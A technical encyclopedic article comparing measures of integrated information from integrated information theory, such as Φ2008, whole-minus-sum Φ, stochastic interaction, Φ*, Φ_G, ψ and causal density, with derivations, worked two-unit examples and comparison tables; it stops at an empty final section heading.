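# Alternative measures of integrated information

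## Tononi's phi and the first measures for recorded data

Integrated information is meant to measure how much information a system carries as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. It is central to integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with integrated information. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published the theory in 2004 and has since revised it several times with his colleagues. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version, equates each experience with the structure of causes and effects that a physical system has on itself. It measures the quantity of consciousness by a number, Φ (phi), which sums up that structure.

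Phi is supposed to be large only where a system has many possible states and cutting it apart would make a difference. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, point out that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex and thalamus, yet only the cortex and thalamus are essential for consciousness. Consciousness also fades early in the night, although the neurons stay about as active as in quiet wakefulness, and generalized seizures suspend it although the neurons fire more strongly. Neither the number of neurons nor their activity explains these differences. The number of states a system can enter doesn't explain them either. The sensor chip of a megapixel camera has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but the camera would work as before if the chip were cut into a million separate photodiodes.

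Nobody has computed phi for a brain, so other researchers have built similar measures that need only recordings of activity. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) compare six of these in *Measuring Integrated Information*. Five of the six derive from the version of phi that Balduzzi and Tononi published in 2008, which Mediano et al. call Φ2008.

### The information theory behind the measures

Entropy is the uncertainty about which state a variable X is in:

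H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a system with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X, and it comes out the same if X and Y change places:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

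The Kullback–Leibler divergence expresses how far one probability distribution, q, departs from another, p. It is zero only if the two are identical:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Let X₀ be the past state of a system and X₁ its present state. The time-delayed mutual information, I(X₀;X₁), is how much information the present state of the whole system provides about its past state. A partition divides the system into non-overlapping parts. If there are two parts, A and B, each has its own past and present states (A₀ and A₁, B₀ and B₁) and its own time-delayed mutual information.

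The minimum information partition is the one across which the system loses least when one treats the parts separately. If f(P) is the loss across a partition P, then

minimum information partition = the P with the smallest f(P) / K(P), where K(P) = min( H(A), H(B) )

Dividing by K(P) corrects a bias toward partitions that split off a single unit. One unit can share only a little information with the rest of the system, so splitting it off nearly always loses less information than cutting the system in half. Without the correction, the search would nearly always choose such a split. K(P) is used only to choose the partition. Integrated information is the loss f(P) across that partition, not divided by K(P).

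### How Φ2008 works

Balduzzi and Tononi considered systems of discrete units that update simultaneously, each by a fixed rule, with no memory beyond the previous step (Markov systems). Their calculation starts by imposing every possible past state on the system with equal probability. This maximum-entropy distribution represents complete ignorance of the past. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each past state led to the system's actual present state. The divergence of this distribution from the maximum-entropy distribution is the information that the present state generates about the past.

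In one of their examples, each of three AND gates fires only if both of the others have just fired. The system has eight possible past states. If it is now in state 001, its past state must have been 110, so the present state rules out the other seven and generates 3 bits of information. If all three gates are silent, four past states could have led there, and the system generates only 1 bit.

The next step repeats the calculation for each part on its own and treats whatever reaches it from the other parts as noise. Multiplying the results gives the distribution over past states that the parts specify between them. For a system now in state x₁, with its parts in states a₁ and b₁, the loss across the partition is the divergence between what the whole specifies and what the parts specify:

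φ(x₁) = D( p(X₀|x₁) ‖ p(A₀|a₁) p(B₀|b₁) )

The last step is to find the weakest partition, and another of their examples shows why. In it, four units form two pairs. The units in each pair copy each other, and nothing connects the pairs. The present state of the four units completely determines their past state, which gives 4 bits. But each pair determines its own past and accounts for 2 of those bits, so a cut between the pairs loses no information, and φ is zero. A cut through both pairs would give 4 bits, and with only that cut, two unrelated systems would look like a single integrated one.

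*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced a revised theory, IIT 3.0. This version counts what a state specifies about the future as well as the past, measures differences by the earth mover's distance instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and distinguishes a small φ for single mechanisms from a big Φ for the structure they form together. A later revision, IIT 4.0, has a system-level quantity, φ_s, used to identify the set of units that is conscious, and a structure-level quantity, Φ, which is the sum of the φ values of everything in that set's cause–effect structure.

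### Why nobody can compute phi for a brain

All these versions begin by giving every state equal probability, which causes most of their problems. Membrane potentials and electroencephalogram (EEG) voltages vary continuously. A variable that can take any value on the real line has no unique maximum-entropy distribution, because a constant density, however low, adds up to infinity over an infinite line. Hard limits on the range would solve the problem, but Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrated information theory* that membrane potentials and field potentials have no such limits.

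Memory is a further obstacle, because if the next state depends on more than the present one, imposing a state at a single moment does not determine what follows. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, list some ways to fill in the earlier states: making them random and independent, setting them all to zero, or generating them from a model of the system. These give different answers, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. Brain dynamics have memory at the scales on which neuroscientists usually model them, so phi may not be well defined for a brain.

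Even for a brain of discrete, memoryless units, the calculation would require the probability of moving from every state to every other. With 100 units that are either on or off, there are about 10^30 starting states, and an experimenter would have to impose each one or wait for the brain to enter it many times. A recording contains only the states that happened to occur. Searching for the weakest partition adds more computation. Arsiwalla and Verschure (2018), in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, note that the number of partitions grows as the Bell number, which is 4,140 for eight units and about 52 trillion for twenty. Researchers commonly consider only divisions into two parts, which leaves 127 for eight units, but this number still roughly doubles with each added unit.

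### One formula, two measures

Barrett and Seth addressed this by replacing the imposed distribution with the spontaneous one, which is how often the system actually visits each of its states. The spontaneous distribution exists for continuous variables and for systems with memory, and researchers can estimate it from a recording if the recording's statistics do not drift over time. This change allows two different measures.

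The reason lies in the average of Φ2008 over all present states. Averaging the divergence gives an expression in conditional entropies:

H(A₀|A₁) + H(B₀|B₁) − H(X₀|X₁)

This is the extra uncertainty about the past that comes from considering each part alone. The same average also has an expression in mutual information:

I(X₀;X₁) − I(A₀;A₁) − I(B₀;B₁)

This is the information that the whole carries about its past, minus what the parts carry about theirs. To see how the two are related, write each mutual information as an entropy minus a conditional entropy. The second expression then equals the first, minus the quantity

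H(A₀) + H(B₀) − H(X₀)

which is the mutual information between the two parts at a single moment, I(A₀;B₀). When every past state is equally likely, the parts are independent of each other, this term is zero, and the expressions agree. For a single couple of on-off units that copy each other, for instance, both give 2 bits. Under the spontaneous distribution the parts of an interacting system usually do correlate, the term is positive, and the expressions come apart.

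The expression in mutual information is whole-minus-sum Φ. Barrett and Seth called it Φ_E, with E for "empirical", and preferred it because it directly expresses the idea of a whole that exceeds the sum of its parts. The expression in conditional entropies is stochastic interaction, which is older than Φ2008. The mathematician Nihat Ay introduced it without reference to consciousness in his 2001 preprint, *Information geometry on complexity and stochastic interaction*. He wanted a measure of complexity for units that influence one another over time, since the usual measures compared only their states at one moment. A journal published the preprint in 2015. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, describe stochastic interaction as the divergence between the real system and a fully split model, in which each unit's next state depends only on its own present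 state.

Once averaged, Φ2008 has the form of Ay's measure with the direction of time reversed and a uniform distribution over the past. The two are therefore mathematically closer than Balduzzi and Tononi's view of them suggests. They knew of Ay's measure but thought theirs different in kind, because theirs compares the whole with the parts rather than the parts with one another.

For a system whose statistics do not change, the mutual information between the parts is the same at every moment, so the time index can go. The relation between the two measures is then

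stochastic interaction = whole-minus-sum Φ + I(A;B)

Stochastic interaction thus includes any correlation between the parts at one moment, whether caused by their influence on each other or by a disturbance that affects both. Whole-minus-sum Φ subtracts that correlation. Both measures have drawbacks, since whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative and stochastic interaction can exceed all the information the system carries about its past.

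### From covariances to numbers

Estimating entropies from data is hard, and harder with every added channel. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, however, the entropies depend only on covariances, which are easy to estimate. One needs the covariance matrix of the channels at one moment, Cov(X), and the matrix of covariances between past and present, Cov(X₀,X₁). From these follows the partial covariance, which describes the variation in the past state that the present state leaves unexplained:

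Cov(X₀|X₁) = Cov(X₀) − Cov(X₀,X₁) Cov(X₁)⁻¹ Cov(X₁,X₀)

The time-delayed mutual information is half the logarithm of a ratio of determinants:

I(X₀;X₁) = ½ log( det Cov(X₀) / det Cov(X₀|X₁) )

The same formula applies to each part, with the rows and columns that belong to it, and subtraction gives whole-minus-sum Φ. For stochastic interaction one needs only the partial covariances:

½ log( det Cov(A₀|A₁) · det Cov(B₀|B₁) / det Cov(X₀|X₁) )

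Many recordings are not Gaussian. The activity of populations of spiking neurons, for example, often follows an exponential distribution. For such data, Barrett and Seth proposed Φ_AR ("auto-regressive phi"), which is calculated in the same way but justified differently. For any distribution, the partial covariance equals the covariance of the errors left by a linear regression of the past state on the present one. Φ_AR therefore measures how much better linear regression predicts the past from the present for the whole system than for its parts separately. For Gaussian data, it is identical to Φ_E. For other data, it is still easy to compute, but it captures only linear dependence and no longer measures information in the strict sense.

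Barrett and Seth tested the measures on simulated networks of eight units. At each step, a unit's new value is the weighted sum of its inputs plus independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. In most networks, every connection has a weight of 0.25. The table gives their results for a lag of one step, in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The last column shows a version of Φ2008 that they adapted to continuous units by choosing a maximum-entropy distribution with the same variances as the units.

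| Network of eight units | Φ_E | Stochastic interaction | Adapted Φ2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.0323 | 0.0323 | 0.0323 |
| One-way ring | 0.0645 | 0.0645 | 0.0645 |
| Two-way ring | 0.1283 | 0.1387 | 0.1313 |
| Every unit linked weakly to every other | 0.0795 | 0.0894 | 0.0755 |
| Best network found, fixed strengths | 0.2502 | 0.2652 | 0.1254 |
| Best network found, free strengths | 0.2965 | 0.3012 | 0.2647 |

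The first values are easy to check by hand. With a connection strength of 0.25, the variance of a unit in the middle of the chain settles at about 1/(1 − 0.25²), or 1.067. New noise contributes 1 of this, and the preceding unit contributes the rest. Severing the connection between them loses ½ log 1.067, or 0.0323 nats, of information. Cutting the chain in the middle severs one connection. Halving the one-way ring severs two, which doubles the loss, and halving the two-way ring severs four, which very nearly quadruples it.

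The computed values also fit the identity between the two measures. In the chain and the one-way ring, no two units correlate at the same moment, so Φ_E and stochastic interaction agree. In the two-way ring, a shared neighbour drives units two places apart, which creates mutual information of 0.0104 nats between the halves. This equals the difference between the two measures' values, 0.1387 and 0.1283.

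Less predictably, adding a few long-range shortcuts to the two-way ring, as in a "small-world" network, left Φ_E almost unchanged. Barrett and Seth also searched for networks with high Φ_E using a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best over many generations. Under the same limits as the two-way ring, with two inputs of 0.25 to each unit, it found a network with about twice the ring's Φ_E. The best networks had very irregular wiring, which fits the idea that integrated information needs parts that both differ from one another and interact.

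The simulations also gave some reason to trust estimates from data. Across ten recordings of 3,000 time points each, the standard deviation of Φ_E stayed below 11 per cent of its mean in all but one of the networks tested for this, and the exception arose from the choice of partition. Replacing the Gaussian noise with exponential noise barely changed the results, which supports Φ_AR. The close match with Φ2008 in most rows is limited support, because the networks are small and linear and the last column shows an adaptation of Φ2008 for which Barrett and Seth had to choose the maximum-entropy distribution.

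### What a system could do and what it does

Changing the distribution made the calculation possible, but it also changed what was being measured. Φ2008 depends on how a system would respond to every state an experimenter might impose, including states it never enters by itself, and Barrett and Seth described it as a measure of capacity. Φ_E depends only on what the system has done, and they called it a measure of process, closer to William James's view of consciousness than to Tononi's.

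A silent network illustrates the difference. Balduzzi and Tononi found that a network in an inactive state can still have positive φ, because its silence rules out some of the past states that could have been imposed on it. If the same network stays silent throughout a recording, its spontaneous distribution contains only one state and has zero entropy. There is then no uncertainty about the past for the present state to reduce, so whole-minus-sum Φ and stochastic interaction are both zero.

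Tononi and his colleagues therefore use equal probabilities as a matter of principle. Albantakis and her co-authors hold that consciousness exists for the system itself and cannot depend on what an outside observer records, so one must evaluate information against the uniform distribution of possible states rather than an observed one. On this view, Barrett and Seth's practical method measures something other than phi.

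Barrett and Seth accepted much of this. Φ2008 has a value for each state the system enters, whereas Φ_E has one value for a whole stretch of stationary activity. If consciousness were identical to Φ_E, its level would stay constant through such a stretch and change only when the statistical relations between brain regions changed. Barrett and Seth thought this fitted the evidence from waking, sleep and seizures reasonably well. They also thought that the difference between capacity and process shrinks in long recordings of a system that eventually visits all its states. But they saw no need to equate consciousness with integrated information, which might help explain some aspects of consciousness without being the same thing.

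## Measures designed to stay within bounds

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, regard the negative values of whole-minus-sum Φ and the excessive values of stochastic interaction as failures. If integrated information is what the whole adds to its parts, they argue, it must satisfy

0 ≤ integrated information ≤ I(X₀;X₁)

A measure of integrated information should be zero if the present state provides no information about the past or if the parts are independent. The average of Φ2008 over a system's states meets both conditions.

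### Shared noise and identical units

Suppose that two units influence neither each other nor their own later states. Each receives new Gaussian noise at every step, and the two noise inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The units rise and fall together, but their past provides no information about their present. Integrated information should be zero, and whole-minus-sum Φ is. Stochastic interaction, however, equals the mutual information between the units at a single moment:

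−½ log(1 − 0.9²) = 0.83 nats

This value grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

Whole-minus-sum Φ fails when two units are always in the same state. Each unit then has all the information that the pair has about its past, so the formula subtracts that information twice from a total that includes it once. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of two bits that always agree and never change, for which Φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Φ can also be negative when the units agree imperfectly. Oizumi and colleagues found negative values in a pair of units with connection strengths of 0.4 once the noise correlation exceeded about 0.2. Barrett and Seth had missed both problems because the noise in their simulated networks was always uncorrelated.

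Tegmark wants a measure that is never negative but considers the upper bound debatable. He describes two bits that start at 00 and move with equal probability to 00 or 11. The past state is certain, so the time-delayed mutual information is zero, but stochastic interaction (calculated forward in time, as Ay defined it) is 1 bit. One can object to counting this bit because no information passes between the two units, or defend counting it because information flowing into both units links them. Stochastic interaction still cannot exceed the mutual information between the parts' histories, with past and present taken together.

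Whether to accept the upper bound therefore depends on whether a common input counts as integrating a system. IIT favours the bound because it is about the effects that parts have on one another. There is also a practical reason to favour it, since a shared disturbance in a recording may come from tissue that the electrodes do not cover.

### Φ*: decoding with the wrong model

Masafumi Oizumi, Shun-ichi Amari, Toru Yanagawa, Naotaka Fujii and Naotsugu Tsuchiya proposed Φ* (phi-star) to meet both bounds. It keeps the time-delayed mutual information as the total but subtracts a different quantity from it.

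Their idea is to treat mutual information as the performance of a decoder, which receives the present state and infers the past one. Matched decoding uses the system's true probabilities, p(X₁|X₀), and extracts all of I(X₀;X₁). Mismatched decoding uses false probabilities and generally extracts less. For Φ*, the false probabilities are those of a system whose parts ignore each other:

q(X₁|X₀) = p(A₁|A₀) p(B₁|B₀)

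This split decoder has the correct model of each part by itself but no model of any influence between them. If I* is the information it can still extract, then

Φ* = I(X₀;X₁) − I*

Information theorists had already worked out I* for communication channels whose receiver has the wrong model of the channel. It is the largest value, over all β, of

I*(β) = −Σ p(x₁) log Σ p(x₀) q(x₁|x₀)^β + Σ p(x₀,x₁) log q(x₁|x₀)^β

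The inner sum runs over past states. Values of the exponent β above 1 sharpen the decoder's probabilities, and values below 1 flatten them. At β = 0 the evidence has no effect on the decoding and the formula gives zero, so the maximum is never negative. Decoding with a false model also cannot extract more information than decoding with the true one. I* and Φ* therefore both lie between zero and the total.

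The identical units show why β is necessary. The split decoder treats them as independent and counts the same evidence twice, which squares the true probabilities. Setting β to ½ undoes the squaring, so the decoder extracts all the information and Φ* is zero. With shared noise and no influence over time, there is no information to extract, so Φ* is again zero. Oizumi and his co-authors also proved that Φ* equals the original measure if one imposes the maximum-entropy distribution on the past.

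They then calculated the measures for an awake macaque, using recordings from electrodes on the surface of its left hemisphere. Pairing neighbouring electrodes gave 64 channels, and the lag between past and present ranged from 1 to 500 milliseconds. Φ* stayed positive and below the time-delayed mutual information, and it peaked at a lag of about 20 milliseconds. Whole-minus-sum Φ was negative at short lags. Stochastic interaction remained large at long lags, even as the mutual information approached zero.

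The violations occur in real data as well as in contrived examples. But the analysis treated every channel as a separate part instead of searching for the minimum information partition, which probably made whole-minus-sum Φ look worse. If many channels share some information, the formula subtracts it once for each of them. The search has an unsolved problem with continuous variables, because their entropy can be negative, and dividing by K(P) then makes no sense.

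For Gaussian data, Φ* depends only on covariances, as the earlier measures do. Mediano and colleagues found an error in the Gaussian formula printed in the 2016 paper. They derived a new formula and checked it by numerical integration. The simulated values in the 2016 paper agree with theirs, so the error seems to affect only the printed formula.

### Φ_G: the nearest system without cross-connections

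Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, compare the real system with models of a disconnected one. They consider every joint distribution q of past and present in which no part influences another over time:

q(A₁|X₀) = q(A₁|A₀) and q(B₁|X₀) = q(B₁|B₀)

Under this constraint, B's past adds no information about A's present beyond what A's past provides, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

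Information geometry treats each probability distribution as a point in a space. The models that satisfy the constraint form a surface in that space, and a system whose parts interact usually lies off the surface. Projecting the system onto the surface means finding the model closest to it. Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the divergence between the two:

Φ_G = min D(p‖q), over all q that satisfy the constraint

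A divergence is never negative, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because the surface includes all models in which past and present are independent. The closest of these has a divergence of I(X₀;X₁) from the real system, so the closest model on the whole surface cannot be farther away.

The fully split models behind stochastic interaction must satisfy a stronger constraint:

q(X₁|X₀) = q(A₁|A₀) q(B₁|B₀)

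This cuts the influences over time and also any correlation between the parts' present states that their past does not explain. In the shared-noise example, that correlation accounts for all 0.83 nats. Φ_G leaves that correlation in place, so its value there is zero.

For Gaussian data, one can write the system as X₁ = W X₀ + E, where the matrix W holds the connection strengths and E is noise. The disconnected model sets every connection between different parts to zero and refits the rest, which leaves larger errors, E′. Then

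Φ_G = ½ log( det Cov(E′) / det Cov(E) )

(Amari and colleagues print this ratio upside down in their 2017 paper, which would make Φ_G negative.) Φ_G therefore measures how much the error in predicting the present grows without the cross-connections. It is related to Granger causality, an econometric method that counts one signal as a cause of another if its past improves the prediction of the other. Both methods infer influence from observation alone, whereas IIT defines causes by what would happen if someone intervened. Finding E′ takes a numerical search, and Mediano and colleagues describe Φ_G as very hard to calculate compared with their other five measures.

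### How the geometric measures are ordered

Φ* has a similar interpretation, as the divergence from the closest of a family of models that differ only in β. This allowed Amari and colleagues to compare the measures by comparing their sets of models. If one set contains another, its closest model is at least as close to the real system, so its measure is at most as large. They also considered a further measure, Φ_DS, whose models lack the direct interaction terms between one unit's past and another's present but keep all other terms. For the same partition, they proved that

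stochastic interaction ≥ Φ_G

stochastic interaction ≥ Φ_DS

Φ* ≥ Φ_DS

They established no order between Φ* and Φ_G.

Φ*, Φ_G and Φ_DS all stay within the bounds, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Amari and his co-authors prefer Φ_G because its models remove the influences between parts and nothing else. The models behind Φ_DS don't do this, because the closest of them can still have non-zero connection strengths between units if the noise is correlated. This is a good reason to choose Φ_G if integration is understood, as in IIT, as parts influencing one another, but a weaker one for someone interested in information that only the whole system carries.

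### ψ: synergy without redundancy

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, helps to explain why whole-minus-sum Φ goes negative. It divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four amounts. With the pasts of A and B as sources and the present of the whole system as the target,

I(X₀;X₁) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

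Redundancy is information that either source provides by itself, and synergy is information available only from both together. An exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which fires if exactly one of its two inputs is on, shows pure synergy when the inputs are random. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it.

The past of A alone provides the redundancy and A's unique information, and the past of B alone provides the redundancy and B's unique information. Subtracting both from the total removes the redundancy twice and leaves synergy minus redundancy. Whole-minus-sum Φ is close to this, but it subtracts only the information each part's past provides about its own present, so information that moves from one part to the other also remains. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) therefore describes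 it as a balance between information transfer and redundancy.

Mediano and colleagues suggest interpreting whole-minus-sum Φ as "net synergy". A negative value then means that redundancy exceeds synergy, which is less puzzling than negative integration. This interpretation makes the lower bound unnecessary, but it makes zero ambiguous, since a system with large but equal amounts of synergy and redundancy scores the same as two unconnected units.

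Virgil Griffith's measure ψ, or integrated synergy, dates from 2014 and keeps only the synergy:

ψ = I(X₀;X₁) − (redundancy + unique to A + unique to B)

Synergy meets both bounds, but Shannon's information theory doesn't determine its value. One can calculate the information from A, from B and from both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns. The missing equation has to come from a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one.

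The choice matters even for two on-off units that copy each other. Each unit's past provides one of the 2 bits in the total. For Gaussian systems, Mediano, Seth and Barrett set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two parts' contributions. The same rule would give the copying pair 1 bit of redundancy, although the two bits are independent, and ψ would be 1 bit. Griffith and the neuroscientist Christof Koch instead look for the smallest total compatible with each part's own relation to the target. Under their rule, the pair has no redundancy or synergy, so ψ is zero.

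### Causal density

Causal density is the average transfer entropy over all ordered pairs of parts. The transfer entropy from one part to another is how much the first part's past improves the prediction of the second part's present when the pasts of the second part and all the remaining parts are already known. Causal density isn't derived from Φ2008, and it needs neither a definition of redundancy nor a search for a minimum information partition.

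Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari rejected the sum of transfer entropies because it can exceed the total information the system carries from past to present. In their example, two on-off units both take the exclusive-or of their previous states. Once one unit's past is known, the other unit's past adds 1 bit about the first unit's present. This holds in both directions, so the transfers sum to 2 bits. The system carries only 1 bit from past to present, because the two units' new states are always equal.

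The objection applies to the sum but not to the average, which is 1 bit here. Mediano and colleagues proved that the average never exceeds the time-delayed mutual information, because no single transfer can exceed it. However, pairs that transfer nothing lower the average. In a one-way ring of eight units with independent noise, only 8 of the 56 ordered pairs transfer anything, so causal density is one seventh of the transfer along each connection, and it would keep falling as the ring grew.

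### Sixteen kinds of information

Partial information decomposition treats the present as a single target, so it separates the sources of information but not its destinations. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) extended it to separate both, in a method called integrated information decomposition, or ΦID. Information in the past of two units can be redundant, unique to the first, unique to the second or synergistic, and the same four possibilities exist for the present. Pairing each past possibility with each present one gives sixteen "atoms", such as information that was synergistic and becomes unique to the first unit. The latest published version of the method is in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025).

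They illustrate it with three pairs of on-off units, each of which carries exactly 1 bit from past to present:

- **Copy:** the second unit copies the first unit's previous state, and the first takes a random state.
- **Exclusive-or:** the first unit takes the exclusive-or of both previous states, and the second takes a random state.
- **Parity:** both units take random states, except that they agree if they agreed before and differ if they differed before.

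All three have a whole-minus-sum Φ of 1 bit, but each has a different non-zero atom. In the copy system, unique information moves between units. In the exclusive-or system, synergistic information becomes unique to one unit, and in the parity system it stays synergistic. Working through the definitions of the measures gives these values, in bits:

| System | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Stochastic interaction | Φ* | Φ_G | ψ | Causal density |
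|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the parity system, the pair's past determines whether the two units will agree but provides no information about the present of either unit alone. The real system therefore satisfies the constraint behind Φ_G, so Φ_G is zero even though the pair preserves a bit that neither unit carries. ψ includes that bit but not the transfer in the copy system. Mediano, Rosas and their co-authors conclude that the existing measures capture different things in principle, rather than approximating one quantity with varying accuracy. The table supports this, since the measures disagree even without estimation error or a choice of partition.

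The decomposition can also be used to correct whole-minus-sum Φ. Nine of the sixteen atoms contribute positively to this measure, and one, the information that is redundant in the past and still redundant in the present, contributes negatively. Each part's own time-delayed mutual information includes this atom, so the formula subtracts it twice. Adding it back once gives a corrected measure, Φ^R. For Tegmark's two frozen bits, this atom is 1 bit, and Φ^R is zero instead of −1. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) reports that in a simulated pair of units with correlated noise, Φ^R approaches zero as the correlation rises, whereas whole-minus-sum Φ becomes negative. But Φ^R has the same weakness as ψ. Only fifteen equations constrain the sixteen atoms, so researchers must supply the last one by choosing a definition of redundancy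 that covers both past and present.

### Synergy measures for IIT itself

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, reintroduces synergy into Tononi's theory. He points out that recent versions of phi also have problems with the bounds. The φ of IIT 4.0 avoids negative values only because its formula replaces them with zero, and it can exceed the information it is supposed to be part of. Φ2008 respects the upper bound on average, but for a single state it can exceed the entropy of the whole system.

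He proposes four measures of the synergy that a system's past and future have about its present state. As in IIT, he initially treats all past states as equally likely. The partition divides the past and the future into parts but leaves the present whole. He uses the IIT 4.0 definition of information, which takes the largest term of the Kullback–Leibler sum instead of adding the terms.

- **φ^S1** is the smaller of two synergies, one among the parts' pasts and one among their futures. It stays closest to IIT 4.0.
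- **φ^S2** counts whatever no single piece provides, where each part's past and each part's future is a separate piece.
- **φ^S3** joins each part's past to its future and counts what no part provides by itself.
- **φ^S4** counts only what remains unavailable until every piece is present.

The last three have a fixed order:

0 ≤ φ^S4 ≤ φ^S3 ≤ φ^S2 ≤ total information about the present state

φ^S1 has no fixed place in it.

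Griffith's measures differ most from IIT on the two units that copy each other. For the past alone, Φ2008, IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 all give this pair 2 bits, which is all the information its present state carries about its past, because each unit depends entirely on the other. Synergy gives it zero, because the two streams of information never combine. Griffith compares the pair to a brain whose hemispheres only copy their states back and forth, and doubts that such a brain would have a single experience. For a pair in which one unit is an AND gate and the other an exclusive-or gate, synergy is higher, at 0.75 bits compared with an average of 0.5 for IIT 4.0. Griffith thinks this fits better with what people mean by complexity, but he accepts that IIT could consistently keep its own notion of a system that cannot be cut in space.

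These comparisons use only the half of φ^S1 that concerns the past. The full measure was zero for every example Griffith tried, so it could not distinguish them. φ^S1 and φ^S3 can now be computed for divisions into two or three parts. φ^S2 and φ^S4 need a synergy among at least four pieces, and researchers are still working on reliable methods for computing that. In the form Griffith recommends for IIT, all four measures also need the probability of every transition from equally likely past states, which nobody can obtain for a brain. He notes that the measures also work with ordinary mutual information, but he has tested them only on small networks of logic gates.

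## How the measures compare on the same systems

### A pair of units

The measures differ even on a system of two units. At each step, each unit's new value is 0.4 times its own last value plus 0.4 times the other's, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The two noise inputs have correlation c. Oizumi and colleagues used this system to show that whole-minus-sum Φ can be negative, and Mediano and colleagues began their comparison with it.

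The calculation of whole-minus-sum Φ for c = 0 shows how the numbers arise. Both units receive 0.4 times the sum of their last values, so the next sum is 0.8 times the last one plus noise. Its variance S must satisfy S = 0.64 S + 2, which gives 5.556. Each unit then has a variance of 0.16 × 5.556 + 1 = 1.889, and the covariance between the units is 0.889. The determinant of the covariance matrix is 1.889² − 0.889² = 2.778. Someone who knows the past can predict the present except for the noise, whose determinant is 1, so

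I(X₀;X₁) = ½ log(2.778 / 1) = 0.5108 nats

The covariance between one unit's past and its own present is 0.4 × (1.889 + 0.889) = 1.111. Dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.588, and

I(A₀;A₁) = −½ log(1 − 0.588²) = 0.2123 nats

Whole-minus-sum Φ is therefore 0.5108 − 2 × 0.2123 = 0.086 nats. Working through the published formulas for the other measures gives these values, in nats:

| Measure | c = 0 | c = 0.4 |
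|---|---|---|
| Total information, I(X₀;X₁) | 0.511 | 0.511 |
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | 0.086 | −0.144 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.211 | 0.241 |
| ψ | 0.193 | 0.107 |
| Φ* | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Φ_G | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Causal density | 0.106 | 0.077 |

The total stays the same because the pair carries only its sum from one step to the next. Correlated noise raises the variance of the sum and the error in predicting it by the same factor.

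Correlated noise also makes the units more alike, so the past of one unit gives more information about the past of the other. Each unit's information about its own past rises from 0.212 to 0.327 nats. Twice that is more than the whole system's information about its past, so whole-minus-sum Φ is negative. Stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum Φ plus the mutual information between the units at one moment. That mutual information rises from 0.125 to 0.385 nats, slightly more than whole-minus-sum Φ falls, so stochastic interaction rises slightly.

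ψ, Φ* and causal density all fall because less is missing when one considers the units separately. The past of a single unit provides 0.404 nats about the pair's present, up from 0.318. The split decoder behind Φ* extracts 0.460 nats instead of 0.364. For causal density, what matters is the variance in one unit's past that the other's past leaves unexplained. It drops from 1.47 to 1.04, so a transfer has less to add.

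Φ_G does not change, because the connections are the same and correlated noise multiplies the error determinants of both the real system and the disconnected model by 1 − c².

Mediano and colleagues think that a good measure should approach zero as c approaches 1, because the two units then become copies of each other. ψ, Φ* and causal density all approach zero. Φ_G stays at 0.206, which one can defend by pointing out that the connections still operate. But when the units are nearly identical, Φ_G depends entirely on the tiny differences between them, and in a real recording measurement error would hide those differences.

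### Properties that hold for any system

Mediano and colleagues also list general properties of the measures, for systems whose statistics do not change:

| Property | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Stochastic interaction | ψ | Φ* | Φ_G | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never above the total information | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
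| Same if time runs backward | yes | yes | no | unknown | yes | no |
| Same if a channel is rescaled | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explicit formula for discrete and Gaussian data | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Known estimator for any continuous data | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

One entry differs from theirs. Rescaling a channel, say from volts to millivolts, does not change stochastic interaction, because stochastic interaction is whole-minus-sum Φ plus a mutual information, and rescaling affects neither. They state that it does change, because rescaling changes the entropy of a continuous variable, but these entropy changes cancel.

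The last two rows matter most to someone with data. Φ* lacks an explicit formula only because one must search for the best β. Mediano and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data the function being searched has a single peak, so the search is easy. For continuous data that are far from Gaussian, only whole-minus-sum Φ, stochastic interaction and causal density have known estimators.

### Six networks of eight units

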